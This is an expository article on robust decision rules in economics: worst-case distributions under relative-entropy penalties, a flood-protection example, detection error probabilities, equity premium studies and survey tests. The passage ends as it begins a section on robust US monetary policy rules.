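# Displaying and testing the worst-case model behind robust macroeconomic and climate policy

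## Robust rules and the distribution they act on

A robust policy rule is a rule for choosing actions, such as setting an interest rate or a carbon tax, that performs tolerably well even if the policymaker's model of the world is wrong. The usual way to find one is to calculate how badly each candidate rule could do across a range of models and pick the rule whose worst result is least bad. Abraham Wald built a theory of statistical decisions around this idea in the late 1940s. From the 1970s, engineers developed a similar approach, called robust control, for systems whose equations they knew only roughly. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent began to bring this work into economics in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to asset prices, monetary policy and climate policy.

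Under fairly general conditions, a robust rule is also the ordinary best rule for somebody who holds a particular pessimistic set of probabilities, called the *worst-case distribution*. An analyst can compute this distribution, publish it beside the policymaker's original model, and ask whether a sensible person could believe it. This helps because few people can judge whether the coefficients of an interest-rate rule are too cautious, but many more have views about how likely a recession or a flood is.

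### The policymaker and the adversary

The *baseline model* is the model that the policymaker starts from but does not fully trust. In the textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of doubt that a policymaker might have. *Risk* means that the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known, as with a roll of a fair die. *Ambiguity* means not knowing what weights to put on alternative models or parameter values. *Misspecification* is the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong in some unknown way.

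A conventional Bayesian deals with ambiguity by choosing a prior, a set of weights over the models, before the data come in, and then maximising expected utility. A robust policymaker does not commit to a single prior. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe this policymaker as maximising expected utility on the assumption that "a perverse nature" will pick the worst model available, given the rule. This imagined adversary is a device for finding a lower bound on how well a rule performs.

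An unrestrained adversary would make disaster certain, so the analyst has to restrain it. One way is to fix a set of admissible distributions, which lets the adversary choose freely within the set but rules out every distribution outside it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this approach its best-known axioms in 1989. If a town's engineers admit any flood probability from 5% to 20%, the adversary will choose 20%, so all the argument will be about that upper limit.

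The other way is to let the adversary choose any distribution, but with a penalty that grows with its distance from the baseline. The usual measure of distance is *relative entropy*, which is the average, weighted by the alternative probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's alternative probability to its baseline probability. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. If the baseline probability of a flood is 10% and the alternative is 32%, relative entropy is 0.32 × log(0.32/0.10) + 0.68 × log(0.68/0.90), or about 0.18. If the alternative gives positive probability to an event that the baseline rules out, relative entropy is infinite. An adversary penalized this way can therefore make a catastrophe more likely, but cannot introduce one that the baseline rules out.

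The *penalty parameter*, written ξ, is the penalty the adversary incurs per unit of relative entropy. When ξ is very large, the adversary stays close to the baseline and the policymaker behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. A smaller ξ gives a more pessimistic worst case. A policymaker who instead limits the relative entropy of the alternatives is in effect choosing the ξ that makes the adversary stop at that limit.

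The penalised problem has a neat solution. Write p(x) for the baseline probability of outcome x, U(x) for the utility it brings under the rule in question, and n(x) for the factor by which the adversary multiplies p(x). The adversary chooses the factors to make

Σ p(x) n(x) U(x) + ξ Σ p(x) n(x) log n(x)

as small as possible, while keeping the new probabilities summing to one. Differentiating with respect to n(x) gives U(x) + ξ log n(x) + a constant = 0. Hence log n(x) equals −U(x)/ξ plus a constant, and

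worst-case weight on x ∝ p(x) × exp(−U(x)/ξ).

The adversary lowers the probability of good outcomes and raises the probability of bad ones, exponentially in how bad they are. In the 2023 article *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent report that this tilting has been described as a statistical version of Murphy's law. The same formula covers both kinds of doubt. x is an outcome, such as a flood, if the policymaker worries about misspecification, and a model if she worries about ambiguity. In the second case, U(x) is the expected utility of her rule if that model is correct.

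### Flood protection

To illustrate the formula, suppose a town council chooses a level of flood protection, a, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Protection costs a². A flood costs a further 4(1 − a), so complete protection prevents all damage. The council's baseline probability of a flood is 10%.

If the council trusts this figure, its expected cost is a² + 0.4(1 − a), which is lowest at a = 0.20. More generally, someone who believes the flood probability is q should choose a = 2q, up to the maximum of 1.

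Suppose instead that the council wants a robust choice. Utility is the negative of cost, and since the a² is payable whether or not a flood comes, it cancels out of the weights. The worst-case probability of a flood is then

q = 0.1 × exp(4(1 − a)/ξ) ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × exp(4(1 − a)/ξ)].

After the adversary's answer is substituted back into its problem, the council minimises a² + ξ log[0.9 + 0.1 × exp(4(1 − a)/ξ)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 2q again, where q is now the worst-case probability. The robust council therefore chooses the same a as a trusting council that believed the probability was q.

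| Penalty parameter ξ | Protection chosen | Worst-case flood probability | Relative entropy from baseline | Expected cost if 10% is right | Expected cost if 32% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no doubt) | 0.20 | 10% | 0 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 17.5% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 24% | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 32% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

As ξ falls towards zero, protection approaches 1 and the worst-case probability approaches 50%. The probability goes no higher because a flood causes no additional loss in a fully protected town.

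The last two columns show that moving from 0.20 to 0.64 raises the town's expected loss by 0.19 if the baseline is right, and lowers it by the same amount if the flood probability is really 32%. The two levels of protection break even at a probability of 21%. So a councillor who wants 0.64 and faces a colleague who wants 0.20 only needs to show that the probability exceeds 21%. But if every level of protection is on the table, 0.64 is the best choice only for someone who believes the probability is 32%.

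The worst case also depends on what the adversary may change. Suppose the council got its 10% flood probability by equally weighting two hydrological studies, one giving 5% and the other 15%. If the council doubts only the weights, the adversary can shift weight towards the 15% study but cannot push the flood probability above 15%. With ξ = 1, it puts 58% of the weight on that study, which gives a flood probability of 10.8% and protection of about 0.22. The same ξ gave a flood probability of 32% when the adversary could alter that probability directly. A published worst case is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says which doubts it includes. Hansen and Sargent accordingly use one penalty parameter for doubts about the weights and another for doubts about the models themselves.

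### Exchanging the order of choice

The exponential formula gives the worst case for any rule, good or bad. For example, the trusting council chooses a protection level of 0.20, and with ξ = 1 the worst-case flood probability for that choice is 73%. But anyone who believed the probability was 73% would protect the town completely. In general, the distribution that is worst for a rule does not justify choosing that rule, and linking the two requires a further argument.

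The argument comes from the minimax theorem. In the game so far, the council moves first and the adversary replies. If the adversary instead announces a flood probability q first, subject to the same entropy penalty, the council faces an ordinary decision problem with a known probability. It chooses a = 2q, and its expected cost is 4q(1 − q). The adversary maximizes this cost minus the penalty. With ξ = 1, its best announcement is 32%, and the council replies with a = 0.64. Announcing 50% would raise the council's expected cost from 0.87 to 1, but it would raise the penalty by more, from 0.18 to 0.51.

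The cost less the penalty comes to 0.69 whichever side moves first, and the council chooses the same level of protection. The minimax theorem guarantees that the order of moves doesn't matter under certain conditions. When it doesn't matter, the robust rule is the ordinary best reply to the worst-case distribution, so the distribution can be read as a belief that would justify the rule. If the rule is the unique best reply to that distribution, it is also *admissible*, as Hansen and Sargent explain, meaning that no other rule does at least as well under every model and better under some.

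Something similar is true of policies that unfold over time. In the linear models with quadratic objectives that Hansen and Sargent examined in 2004, a planner who has no doubts about her model can solve the problem in two steps. She works out the best action for a known future path of the economy, then replaces that path with her forecast of it. If she doubts the model, only the forecast changes, because she now makes it with a pessimistically distorted model. The worst case here is an ordinary forecasting model with unusual coefficients, which an economist can simulate and compare with past data.

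The standard versions of the theorem require, roughly, that the policymaker can choose a compromise between any two options, and the result can fail otherwise. Suppose the council can build either a complete flood wall, at cost 1, or nothing. With ξ = 1 the robust choice is to build. But once the wall is up a flood does no damage, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the flood probability, and the worst case is the baseline 10%. Someone who believed the probability was 10% would not build, because expected damage without a wall is only 0.4. The value of the game now depends on who moves first, and the chosen rule is no longer the best response to its own worst case. The usual mathematical repair is to let the council randomise between the options, but most towns do not decide about flood walls that way. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that they cannot always justify exchanging the order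 of play.

### Good's proposal and Chamberlain's use of it

If a robust rule comes with a belief that would justify it, one can judge the rule by judging the belief. I. J. Good suggested this in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which summarised and generalised Wald's theory and discussed its relation to rational behaviour. Hansen and Sargent (2019) open a working paper with Good's view that a minimax solution makes sense exactly when the "least favorable initial distribution" is one that a person would consider reasonable given their own beliefs. The "initial distribution" is the prior, and "least favorable" is the older name for worst-case.

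Under Good's test, the councillors would look at the 32% before voting for 0.64. If developers have just paved over the hills upstream, the councillors may find 32% easy to believe. If nothing has changed and the river has flooded about one year in ten for a century, they should probably send the rule back.

The councillors turned to a robust rule because they could not settle on a probability, yet Good asks them to consult their beliefs about that same probability. The request is still coherent, since a person who cannot choose between 8% and 20% may be quite sure that 60% is absurd. For the same reason, the test will be better at ruling out extreme worst cases than at deciding between moderate ones.

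The econometrician Gary Chamberlain took up Good's idea half a century later in *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility* (2000). The paper begins with an investor who must divide one unit of money between two assets and hold them until a later date. She has seen the past returns on both assets and other variables that might help forecast returns. A decision rule maps these data to a share for the first asset. To evaluate a rule, she needs a joint distribution for the data and the future returns, which she could build from a forecasting model and a prior over its parameters. She has no single prior that she trusts, so she looks for the rule with the highest minimum expected utility over a set of such distributions.

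The robust rule then depends on the set of priors. Chamberlain notes that Wald's original criterion could be criticised for giving too much weight to parameter values that were unlikely to begin with. He therefore admits only priors that the investor finds subjectively reasonable, an idea he credits to Good. If the set consists of mixtures of a few reasonable priors, the least favourable distribution is one of these mixtures, and the robust rule is the Bayesian rule for that mixture. Chamberlain's investor judges the candidate priors before the calculation, whereas Good suggests examining the distribution that results from it.

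Chamberlain set up the portfolio problem as motivation and showed how his method would apply to it, but the example he computed is an estimation problem of a kind that arises with data on individual earnings. An economist observes 100 people for two periods after a starting value and wants to know how much of one period's value carries over to the next. The difficulty is that a person's earnings may resemble last year's either because shocks persist or because some people permanently earn more than others. Chamberlain laid out a grid of 120 combinations of persistence and permanent difference, and let the adversary choose a prior over it.

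The least favourable prior gave appreciable weight to only 46 of the 120 points, and these lay along a diagonal on which higher persistence goes with smaller permanent differences. The competing explanations along such a diagonal imply nearly the same correlation between one year and the next, so the data do little to distinguish them. This example supports examining the worst case, because the prior is not extreme and its shape shows the economist which explanations the data can barely tell apart.

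A sequel, Chamberlain's *Minimax Estimation and Forecasting in a Stationary Autoregression Model* (2001), was less reassuring. The paper is about forecasting a series from a short record when the persistence of the series is uncertain. If the forecaster knows the overall variance of the series, the least favourable prior puts probability 1 on the lowest persistence allowed. If that lowest value is zero, the robust forecaster ignores the latest observation and always predicts the long-run average. If the forecaster instead knows the variance of the shocks and is forecasting two or more periods ahead, the prior puts probability 1 on the highest persistence allowed. Chamberlain called both results surprising, and neither prior looks much like a belief anyone would hold after careful thought.

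His remedy was again to restrict the candidates. He allowed six bell-shaped or skewed priors for persistence, with means from 0.05 to 0.95, and let the adversary mix them. For forecasts five and ten periods ahead, the adversary put all its weight on the prior with a mean of 0.95. Chamberlain commented that this is reasonable to the extent that each of the six is reasonable. He is right, but this means the method depends heavily on the initial screening. The adversary may well choose the most extreme prior available, so every prior has to be acceptable as the only belief behind the decision. In 2001 he still listed the portfolio comparison among things it would be interesting to do.

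### What the worst case is a belief about

Hansen and Sargent are sympathetic to Good but do not fully agree with him. In their textbook chapter, they write that the worst-case prior is "arguably worth serious inspection", but that they do not intend it as a prior in which anybody has full confidence, and that it depends on the utility function and the constraints of the decision problem. One could treat robustness as a roundabout way of selecting a prior, but they point out that one could equally treat the prior as a by-product of seeking robustness.

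The worst-case prior can depend heavily on the utility function. In one example, a decision-maker must say which of two statistical models generated some data. When a correct answer is worth the same under either model, and the adversary faces no penalty, the worst-case prior gives each model a probability of 50%. If correctly identifying the second model is worth only half as much, the prior on the first model drops to 22%, even though the data and the models are the same. Similarly, in Chamberlain's forecasting study, the least favourable prior puts 45% of its weight on zero persistence when the aim is to estimate persistence itself. Nearly all the weight lies between 0.77 and 0.98 when the aim is instead to estimate persistence raised to the tenth power, which governs how much of today's value survives ten periods later.

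The flood example behaves the same way, sometimes in an unexpected direction. With the baseline at 10% and ξ at 1, if flood damage doubles to 8(1 − a), the robust council raises its protection from 0.64 to about 0.88. The worst-case flood probability then falls from 32% to about 22%, because the adversary has less to gain when the town is better protected. If damage instead stays at its original level but a shortage of money caps protection at 0.30, the worst-case probability rises to about 65%, even though the council has learned nothing new about the river. The 65% is not a forecast, and its inaccuracy as a forecast alone does not justify rejecting the council's choice. With protection capped, the council would choose the full 0.30 at any flood probability of 15% or more.

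The word "belief" also calls for caution because the same behaviour can have a different source. As Hansen and Sargent note, the penalised criterion ranks choices exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would if she trusted the baseline completely but was more averse to risk. In the town's case, a council that is certain of the 10% and wants to minimise the expected value of exp(cost/ξ) will also choose 0.64 when ξ = 1. An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the councillors fear that their probability is wrong or are very averse to large losses. Good's test seems apt for a council that doubts its probability, but it is not obvious why a council that is certain of the 10% should have to defend a 32% it never used in its reasoning.

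Inspecting the worst case can be useful even to someone who does not believe it. Hansen and Sargent recommend computing it for many values of the penalty parameters and watching how it changes, an exercise they describe as in Good's spirit. A realistic policy model may have dozens of uncertain parameters. Because distortions are penalised, the worst case mainly distorts the parameters that hurt the policy most and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The results can direct research towards the uncertainties that matter for the decision. They can also reveal a baseline prior that the modeller chose for computational convenience and never expected to matter.

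Defending a particular rule does require justifying the choice of ξ, which determines how bad a world the policy will guard against. The natural defence is that the resulting worst case is plausible. For Good this meant that the distribution fits one's own beliefs, but Hansen and Sargent's policymaker does not claim to believe the distribution. Plausible might instead mean that the available data could not easily distinguish the worst case from the baseline. Economists measure this with a detection error probability, the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of the two models. It might also mean that the worst case resembles what real forecasters expect, or that it describes a mechanism a specialist would recognise as possible. These standards can conflict. A short flood record might be compatible with 32% even though every hydrologist who knows the river would dismiss that figure,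 and neither the exponential formula nor the minimax theorem determines whether the council should rely on the record or the hydrologists.

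## Consumption growth and asset prices: testing the worst case against data and surveys

Over long periods shares have paid much more than safe assets, and economists have found the gap hard to explain by risk alone. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* reports post-war US returns of about 2.3% a quarter on shares and 0.3% on a risk-free asset. The difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of about 7.7%, so investors earn roughly 0.25 points of extra return for each point of standard deviation. In standard theory they earn it because shares tend to lose value when people are cutting their consumption. But quarterly growth in total consumption has a standard deviation of only about 0.5%. An investor with logarithmic utility who trusted her model would accept about 0.005 points of extra return for each point of standard deviation, a fiftieth of what she gets.

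Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that investors with a relative risk aversion of about 50 would demand the observed premium. Someone that risk-averse would give up 8.7% of her wealth to avoid a fair coin toss for 10% of it, compared with 0.5% for someone with logarithmic utility. Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody had found values like 50 in how people spread their investments or choose insurance deductibles.

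Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, argued that Tallarini's number mostly measures how much investors doubt their model of consumption growth. Suppose that in an investor's baseline model, consumption grows by an average of 0.495% a quarter, with normally distributed shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.5% and permanently change the level of consumption. If she fears that this model is wrong, the exponential formula gives a worst case in which the shock keeps its standard deviation but its mean falls from zero to −h standard deviations. Here h is the effect of a one-standard-deviation shock on her lifetime utility, divided by the penalty parameter ξ. With the lecture's discount factor of 0.995 a quarter, that effect equals 1, so h = 1/ξ.

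An investor who acts on this gloomier model expects a lower return from any asset that rises and falls with consumption. If a share's return moves by 8 points for a one-standard-deviation shock and h is 0.1, she expects 0.8 points less than the baseline implies, and she will hold the share only if its price is low enough to make up the difference. To an economist who trusts the baseline, the share's expected return then looks 0.8 points too high. In general, the extra return per unit of standard deviation is h itself, which economists call the *market price of model uncertainty*. Doubt can explain the whole premium only if h is about 0.25, so we need to ask whether that much pessimism is reasonable.

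### The detection error probability

Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors calculate how easily a statistician could tell the worst case from the baseline.

1. Choose a value of ξ and solve for the worst-case distribution.
2. Simulate many artificial histories from the baseline, each as long as the real record. For each history, work out which of the two models makes it more likely, and count how often the worst case wins.
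3. Simulate as many histories from the worst case, and count how often the baseline wins.
4. Average the two error rates.

The result is the detection error probability, which is 50% when the two models are identical and approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart.

In the flood example, the town council's baseline flood probability was 10% and its worst case, with ξ at 1, was 32%. With 20 years of records, the likelihood test picks the 32% model if there have been four or more floods. It will do so wrongly 13% of the time if the true probability is 10%, and will wrongly pick the 10% model 8% of the time if the true probability is 32%. The detection error probability is therefore about 10%. It would be 19% with ten years of records and below 1% with a century of them.

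In the consumption model the test needs no simulation. It comes down to whether the average shock in the record lies closer to 0 or to −h, so the dividing line is −h/2. Over T periods the average shock has a standard deviation of 1/√T. Whichever model is true, the average therefore falls on the wrong side of the line with probability

detection error probability = Φ(−h√T/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If h is 0.1 and the record covers 200 quarters, the error probability is 24%. Two centuries of data (T = 800) bring it down to 8%, and getting it below 5% takes about 270 years.

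More frequent observations do not make lower average growth easier to detect. Switching from quarterly to monthly data triples the number of observations but divides h by √3, so h√T stays the same. Changes in volatility, however, can be detected quickly with frequent data, as Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) point out in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, so an adversary who wants to avoid detection will lower average growth and leave volatility alone. The investors in their model do not try to learn which model is right, because finding out from the data would take too long for anyone who discounts the future.

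The test limits how small ξ can be, because a smaller ξ gives a larger h, which makes the worst case easier to detect. The analyst lowers ξ until the detection error probability reaches a chosen floor. The theory does not determine this floor, and the QuantEcon lecture uses 10% for some calculations and 20% for others.

### How much of the premium doubt can explain

Hansen, Sargent and Neng Wang noticed in 2002 that the market price of model uncertainty was nearly the same linear function of the detection error probability in every model economy they tried. Anderson and colleagues explained that, in the continuous-time models they studied, the same shift in the mean of the shocks determines both the price of uncertainty and a bound on the detection error. Choosing a sample length and a tolerable error rate therefore nearly determines the premium, whatever the other details of the model.

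They then computed detection error probabilities for 200 quarters of data. In the simplest case, the probability was 24% at a price of 0.10, 8% at 0.20, 1.7% at 0.30 and 0.2% at 0.40. For a household that smooths its consumption by saving out of an uncertain income, it was similar at 0.10 (23%) but fell faster, to 5% at 0.20 and 0.4% at 0.30. Anderson and colleagues concluded that doubts a statistician would find hard to dismiss can account for up to about half of the observed price of 0.25. The rest has to come from something else, such as trading costs or different preferences.

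Barillas and colleagues use two models of consumption. Shocks are permanent in the first, while in the second consumption returns slowly to a trend. Each shock therefore matters less to lifetime utility in the second model, and the adversary needs a lower penalty to produce the same h. The table below combines the risk-aversion figures in the QuantEcon lecture with values calculated from the formula for 235 quarters of data.

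| Detection error probability | Shift in mean, h | Worst-case annual growth, permanent shocks | Standard errors below the estimate | Equivalent risk aversion, permanent shocks | Equivalent risk aversion, fading shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no doubt) | 0 | 1.98% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 1.76% | 1.7 | 23 | 110 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 1.65% | 2.6 | 34 | 168 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 1.55% | 3.3 | 44 | 215 |
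| 1% | 0.30 | 1.37% | 4.7 | 62 | 303 |

If the last two columns measured a taste for risk, the same people would need very different tastes depending on which consumption model an economist used. Under the doubt reading, a single detection error probability gives almost the same asset prices in both models. This is probably the best argument for the doubt reading, since we cannot tell the two readings apart from prices alone. It also means that ξ should change with the model. Keeping the detection error probability at 10% requires a ξ of about 6 when shocks are permanent and 1.2 when they fade.

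The choice of reading matters for policy. With a 10% detection error and permanent shocks, the lecture's calculations imply that people would give up about 0.25% of their consumption to eliminate ordinary fluctuations and a further 8.7% to eliminate their doubts about the model. A large risk premium would then not support the inference economists had drawn from Tallarini's model, that people would give up much consumption for smoother business cycles.

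Worst-case growth of 1.65% a year instead of 1.98% does not look extreme. After 60 years it leaves consumption about 18% lower if shocks are permanent, but only about 4% lower if they fade. However, doubt alone matches the full premium only at a detection error of about 3%, and the standard errors in the table make the rows with lower growth less plausible. Economists estimate average growth from the same 235 quarters, and a worst case with a 10% detection error lies 2.6 standard errors below that estimate, so an ordinary significance test would reject it. The formula puts worst-case growth more than two standard errors from the estimate for any detection error below 16%, and more than three away at 5%, although according to the QuantEcon lecture it stays inside or very near the two-standard-error band for detection errors between 5% and 20%.

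The two tests give different results because they measure different things. The detection error probability is an average over all the histories that either model might have produced. Average growth in the one history that happened matches the baseline because economists fitted the baseline to it.

Balter and Pelsser (2017), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, avoid using the historical record twice. They argue that history has already shaped the baseline, and that the investor's remaining worry is what the model will miss in future. They therefore imagine a test at a future date. The investor sets the chance of wrongly rejecting the baseline, typically 5%, and the chance of correctly detecting an alternative, typically 80%. She then takes seriously every alternative that the test would detect less often than her chosen detection rate. Balter and Pelsser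 also object to the usual procedure, in which the analyst computes a worst case for one decision and then adjusts ξ until the error rate looks acceptable, whereas their set of models is the same for every decision.

For a constant shift in the mean, their typical values allow any h up to about 2.49/√T. If the investor looks 50 years ahead, the limit is 0.18, which corresponds to a detection error of about 11%. If she trusts the structure of her model for only ten years, the limit is 0.39, which is more than enough to explain the whole premium. So the horizon matters a great deal, and choosing it requires a judgement about how long the economy will keep working in the same way, which can't be settled by a statistical test.

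### When the worst case is persistent

The worst cases in the table lower average growth but do not change its pattern over time. In the income example of Anderson and colleagues, the adversary also changed the pattern. The household's savings protected it well against brief losses of income, so the adversary concentrated on the most persistent part of income and made changes there last even longer.

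In *Long-Run Risk is the Worst-Case Scenario*, Bidder and Dew-Becker (2016) let the adversary choose almost any pattern of consumption growth. Their investor estimates that growth is unpredictable from one quarter to the next, but admits that she may be wrong. She therefore considers every linear model in which growth depends on its own past, however far back. She then makes decisions using the model that gives her the lowest lifetime utility, subject to a penalty based on relative entropy.

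The worst case adds a small, slow-moving trend to growth:

growth in quarter t = average + x(t−1) + noise, with x(t) = β x(t−1) + a small shock.

Here β is the investor's discount factor. An adversary who wants to do the most harm for a given risk of detection chooses a shock that fades at the rate at which the investor discounts the future. This spreads the harm over her whole life in proportion to how much she cares about each date, and is harder to detect than a large, brief disturbance. With a discount rate of 1% a year, half of the shock's effect on growth remains after about 70 years. In the best-known earlier model with persistent growth, by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, the half-life was three years.

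Such an investor most fears that growth will stay below its past average for the rest of her life. But in her model, good news lasts as long as bad news, so after a good quarter she expects decades of slightly faster growth and bids up share prices. When that growth doesn't appear, her returns are lower than she expected.

Bidder and Dew-Becker set two numbers, the penalty and the leverage of shares, to match the average return on shares and the ratio of that return to its volatility. The model then gives an equity premium of 6.33% a year with a risk aversion of only 4.7. The premium would be 1.95% if the investor trusted her estimate of the dynamics. Lower average growth contributes just 0.54 of the 6.33 points, so the mean shift that the earlier studies tested explains little of the premium here. Because the two numbers were chosen to produce the premium, matching it is not evidence for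 the model. The predictability of returns is better evidence, since the calibration did not target it. The ratio of prices to dividends explains 25% of the variation in ten-year returns in the data, and a median of 31% in the model's simulated histories.

They next asked how often an investor would reject the worst case if her original estimate were true. They simulated unpredictable growth and applied a test with a nominal error rate of 5%. It rejected the worst case in 5.5% of 50-year histories and 6.3% of 100-year histories. This result depends on the trend's persistence. When they made the trend less persistent but kept the total risk to lifetime utility the same, the rejection rate in 100-year histories rose to 13.9% for a quarterly persistence of 0.99 and to 82.4% for Bansal and Yaron's value of 0.94.

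Persistence also appears in related work that starts from different assumptions. In Hansen and Sargent (2010), the investor initially gives some weight both to a model with a persistent trend and to one without, and her fear of misspecification makes the persistent model dominate asset prices. In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019), the investor worries that low growth will last and that high growth will not. The price she puts on uncertainty therefore changes over time, whereas in Bidder and Dew-Becker's model the premium the investor herself expects is constant.

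An investor might reasonably worry about any of these worst cases, since she can learn little from a few decades of data about whether a slowdown will last a lifetime. Like worst cases generally, they also depend on her preferences. If she discounts the future at 2.5% a year, the half-life in Bidder and Dew-Becker's model drops from about 70 years to 27.

### What a failure to reject is worth

Critics had complained that Bansal and Yaron's model relies on a pattern in consumption that is very hard to test for. Bidder and Dew-Becker argue that investors are sensible to focus on persistent growth precisely because they cannot rule it out. This is a good reply to someone who calls the fear irrational, but a very weak reason to think the worst case is likely.

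With a century of data, the test can barely distinguish the worst case from unpredictable growth. It fails to reject the worst case 95% of the time if the worst case is true, and 93.7% of the time if growth is unpredictable. Someone who gave the worst case a 10% probability before the test should therefore raise it only to 10.1% if the test fails to reject it. The adversary chose this model partly because it is hard to detect, so it was very likely to survive the test.

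The detection error depends only on the size of h, so a model in which consumption grows by 2.31% a year is exactly as hard to distinguish from the baseline as one in which it grows by 1.65%. Any defence of the lower figure based on this test therefore applies equally to the higher one. The lower figure stands out only because of the harm slower growth would do, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the figure is correct.

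Anderson and colleagues describe their own test as too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, counts both mistakes as equally serious and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data. An investor will rarely be in that position. She may know things about demography or technology, for example, that the consumption series does not record, and under Good's test she would use them. The detection error probability is still useful as a filter. An error probability of 1% is usually enough to reject a worst case, but a worst case with 30% needs support from some other source.

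### Comparing the worst case with household surveys

Surveys of what people expect are another source of evidence and, unlike asset prices, can separate pessimism from a strong dislike of risk. People who merely dislike risk should still make unbiased forecasts, while people who act on a pessimistic distribution, and report it when asked, should make forecasts that are too pessimistic on average.

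Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2025), in *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models*, looked for such errors in the University of Michigan's surveys of US households. Respondents say how much inflation they expect over the next year, and whether they think unemployment will rise, fall or stay about the same. To turn the second answer into a number, the economists assumed that forecasts are normally distributed across households, and that people answer "about the same" when they expect a change smaller than some threshold. For comparison, they used a statistical model that forecasts nine economic series from their values in the previous two quarters. The *belief wedge* is the household forecast minus the statistical one.

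In the 2019 version of the paper, which covers 1982 to 2015, Bhandari and colleagues found that households overpredicted inflation by 1.25 percentage points on average and unemployment by 0.58 points. Both wedges widened in recessions. They also moved together. In QuantEcon's lecture of the same title, which rebuilds the series up to 2019, a single common factor accounts for about four-fifths of their joint variation. Groups that overpredicted inflation more also tended to overpredict unemployment more. People with higher incomes and more education still made these errors, but smaller ones.

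Overpredicting unemployment is pessimistic, but overpredicting inflation is pessimistic only if people regard inflation as bad for the economy. Other evidence suggests they do. When the Bank of England asked households what would happen if prices started to rise faster, between 50% and 80% said the economy would end up weaker.

Because the adversary tilts probabilities towards outcomes with low lifetime utility, the worst-case theory predicts that people will be too pessimistic about each variable in proportion to how closely it moves with bad times. A single level of pessimism has to fit every forecast. Bhandari and colleagues built a business cycle model on this principle, and it predicted that households would overestimate both unemployment and inflation, as they do in surveys. When they removed productivity shocks, the model wrongly predicted that households would underestimate inflation,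 because inflation in that economy falls in bad times. The worst-case model matched the direction of the survey errors but failed to do so when a relevant source of risk was left out, so it passed a more demanding test than simply not being rejected by the data.

The fit required some changes to the theory. Households' pessimism varies considerably from quarter to quarter, so the economists let the penalty vary too, and in some quarters the adversary makes good outcomes more likely. On the figures in the QuantEcon lecture, this would happen in roughly one quarter in six. The distribution in those quarters is no longer a worst case, so Bhandari and colleagues present their model as one of pessimism and optimism, and use the surveys to determine which prevails.

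The surveys also suggest milder doubts than seem necessary to explain share prices. The average pessimism in the lecture is equivalent to a risk aversion of about 6.6, compared with 34 for a 10% detection error in the model with permanent shocks to consumption. The comparison is rough because the business-cycle model contains more sources of risk and each unit of pessimism has a larger effect in it. Even so, explaining the whole equity premium by doubt would require evidence that the people who set share prices are much more pessimistic than the average household.

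That seems unlikely, since the richer households who own most shares make smaller errors than others. Professional forecasters are closer still to the statistical benchmark. When Bhandari and colleagues replaced their statistical forecasts with those of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the household wedges looked much the same, and they describe the professionals' biases as an order of magnitude smaller than households'. A worst case can therefore match one group's expectations but not another's, so an analyst who appeals to surveys has to say whose expectations should count.

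Surveys are also difficult to use as a test of robustness. A robust decision-maker need not believe her worst case, so she may well act as though growth will be 1.65% but tell an interviewer her best estimate of 1.98%. A survey would then find no bias, even though the theory described her behaviour perfectly. Conversely, a household may overpredict inflation because it notices price rises and ignores price falls. Its answers would then resemble a worst case even though they didn't come from doubt about models.

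Even if households acted on exactly the worst-case distribution an economist had computed, this would help explain share prices and recessions but would not make the distribution a good basis for policy. Households in the Michigan survey overpredicted inflation by an average of more than one percentage point over 34 years. A central bank that adopted their forecast would knowingly repeat their error. It may have good reasons to guard against higher inflation than its model predicts, but it would have to find them by examining how its model could fail.

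## United States monetary policy: what robust interest-rate rules were guarding against

A central bank raises interest rates to slow inflation and lowers them to support output and employment. To decide how much to change them, it needs a model of how the economy responds, and any model simple enough to use will be wrong in some way. Around 2000, several economists asked how a central bank should set rates when it doubts its model, and whether it should then change them more aggressively or more cautiously.

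### A small model and a simple rule

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, used two equations that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had estimated from post-war US data. The *output gap* is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. With every variable measured from its target, the equations are

inflation next quarter = weighted sum of the last four quarters' inflation + 0.14 × output gap + shock

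output gap next quarter = 1.16 × output gap − 0.25 × previous output gap − 0.10 × real interest rate + shock,

where the real interest rate is an average over the past year. The weights on past inflation add up to one, so a rise in inflation lasts until the bank pushes output below its sustainable level. Lowering inflation permanently by one point takes about 13 quarters with output 1% too low. The estimates are also imprecise. The effect of interest rates on output, for example, could easily be 30% larger or smaller.

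The bank follows a rule of the form

interest rate = a × inflation + b × output gap.

John Taylor suggested a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 in 1993. Economists call a rule more *aggressive* if these coefficients are larger.

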